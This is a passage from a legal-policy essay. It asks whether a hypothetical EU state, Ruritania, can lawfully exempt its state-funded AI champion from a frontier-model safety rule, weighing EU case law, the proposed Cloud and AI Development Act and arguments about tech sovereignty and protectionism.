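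Ruritania can reasonably answer that others will build these models anyway and a careful company should be among them. The European Commission reasons similarly in recital 16 of its proposal for a Cloud and AI Development Act. It calls the most advanced AI technologies "critical strategic assets" and says the EU must be able to develop and govern them if AI is to match its values and safety standards. The recital also mentions keeping a "competitive edge", so it does not separate safety from industrial goals. The strength of Ruritania's answer depends on the safeguards of the company it backs, and those safeguards can be tested.

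Ruritania could argue that the champion is a controlled channel, like a legal lottery that draws players away from illegal ones. Ruritanians may be downloading models without safeguards, and a good home chatbot might win them over. Ruritania would have to show that the problem is substantial and that it lets the champion expand only as far as needed to draw those users away. A company trying to win the world market would not meet the second condition. The rival's chatbot, if its safeguards are good, could also draw the same users away just as well.

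### When the champion has to obey too

If the safety rule also binds the domestic company the government backs in practice, most of the inconsistency disappears. Under *Hartlauer*, a restriction must genuinely reflect a concern to attain its aim. A government shows that concern more convincingly by delaying the release of a product on which it has spent €1.5 billion than by any ministerial statement.

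A judge would still have to check that the rule binds the champion in practice. A limit of 5×10²⁵ operations applies to the champion's present model, whereas a limit of 10²⁶ would apply only if it trained a larger one. If the laboratory clears the champion in three weeks and takes nine months over the rival, the two companies are not treated equally, even if the law sets the same rule for both. It also matters who decides, because an official whose ministry owns shares in the champion has a stake in the outcome, much like the Austrian dentists whom the authorities consulted about a competitor's clinic.

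If Ruritania extends the rule to its champion only after the rival has sued, the new version may be lawful, but the courts would still have to set aside the fines Ruritania imposed under the old one.

A rule that treats domestic and foreign companies equally must still pass the other legal tests. Denmark applied its vitamin rule to foods regardless of origin, but it lost because it had not assessed the risk. An equal rule can also burden the foreign rival more if the rival has already passed similar safety tests at home. The Court has long expected states to take account of such checks, so Ruritania could ask for the earlier results and test only what they don't cover.

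### Protectionism, or two genuine aims?

Those who suspect Ruritania of protectionism point out that EU law does not accept economic reasons for a restriction. A government that wants to protect its investment has to give another reason, and safety is an attractive one. Judges cannot know what ministers privately think, but they can see how the government treats its own company, where acting on a real fear would cost it money. On this view, the €1.5 billion is the motive, and the exemption shows that the government acted on it.

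Those who defend Ruritania reply that governments routinely regulate what they fund. France owns EDF, the company that runs its nuclear reactors, and a French safety authority can order those reactors to shut down. Few people would conclude from this ownership that the state's concern about radiation is a pretence. The European Commission openly pursues two aims in its June proposal, basing it on one Treaty article for supporting industry and another for common market rules. Members of the European Parliament said in November that the Act should both give Europe more control over essential technologies and help its own industry to grow, Euronews reported.

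The defenders seem right that funding alone should not defeat a safety rule. Many European governments now fund AI, and few of them could adopt such a rule if it did. The critics are right that a government must explain an exemption, and the more it has invested in a company, the less a judge should rely on its claim that the company is safer. The five versions fit this view, because Ruritania gives its domestic company the same amount in all of them and still wins two.

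A related dispute concerns Europe's wish to depend less on foreign technology. In *Build AI, Don't Block Access*, a brief for the International Center for Law & Economics, Barczentewicz (2026) argues against excluding providers because of their nationality. The center says it has received money from many companies and individuals, including firms with interests on both sides of the questions it writes about. The brief does not name them, so readers cannot tell whether they include American cloud companies.

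Barczentewicz published his analysis on 18 May 2026, about two weeks before the Commission's proposal. The heads of 25 European cloud companies had asked for rules that would reserve part of public purchasing for European providers and exclude providers subject to foreign laws that apply outside their own countries. Barczentewicz thinks European users would bear the cost of such rules. SemiAnalysis ranks providers that rent out computing power for AI, and only three companies based in the EU reach its top three tiers. One of them, Nebius, emerged from the Russian company Yandex. According to ICLE, training a large model with a provider one tier lower costs about 15% more in SemiAnalysis's main scenario, even at the same hourly price, while the difference for running a finished model is under 1%.

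He also doubts that exclusion would keep data out of foreign hands. In September 2024, in *King v. OVH*, a Canadian court upheld an order requiring the French cloud company OVH to hand over data about its subscribers held on servers in France, Britain and Australia. OVH's appeal was still pending in early 2026.

The Canadian case bears on the legal question of suitability, because excluding foreign companies achieves less if foreign courts can also reach European ones. It weakens the argument for exclusion but does not defeat it, because a measure can be suitable if it reduces a risk without removing it, and one Canadian order does not show that OVH is as exposed to American law as an American company is. The cost argument is sound for companies that train the largest models, but it depends heavily on one research firm. Even so, a state is entitled to pay for more protection if no milder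 measure would give it as much.

Barczentewicz would let member states adopt stricter rules for their own administrations where they judge this necessary, which is similar to the fifth version of the example. For everyone else, he wants the EU to speed up permits for data centres, expand the electricity grid and make it easier for companies to raise capital.

The European Commission's *European Tech Sovereignty, accompanied by an EU Open Source Strategy* (2026) makes the opposing case. The Commission says that outside suppliers account for more than four-fifths of the digital technology the EU uses, and that other countries increasingly use such dependence as a weapon, for instance through export controls. It defines technological sovereignty as Europe's ability to develop, control and scale critical technologies while reducing strategic dependencies and resisting foreign interference. In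 *Commission proposes tech sovereignty package to strengthen Europe's digital autonomy and resilience* (2026), its president, Ursula von der Leyen, said that Europe "cannot afford to depend on others" for the technologies that keep hospitals running and energy grids stable.

The European Commission denies that this means protectionism, isolation or decoupling, and the denial is partly convincing. Much of its plan is about building capacity, as Barczentewicz wants. The Commission estimates that data centres will need around €200 billion by 2036, mostly from private investors, and that Europe's chip industry will need another €120 billion. The proposal also leaves private buyers free to choose for now, and the Commission expects its ownership rules to affect only a small share of the public sector's uses. But giving bidders points for using European software favours European industry, even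 when it is called sovereignty.

Other critics think the proposal does too little. *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* (Irion and Warso, 2026), a report for the think tank Open Future, concludes that the proposal is more likely to preserve the status quo than to help public buyers build up a European alternative. If these critics are right, the proposal would do little to protect European companies, whatever its intention.

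Neither side of this dispute gives Ruritania much support. Barczentewicz would object to a limit based on a company's nationality. The Commission's argument concerns dependence on suppliers from outside the EU, but the rival is European. Shutting it out to help a domestic company would leave that market with one fewer European supplier.
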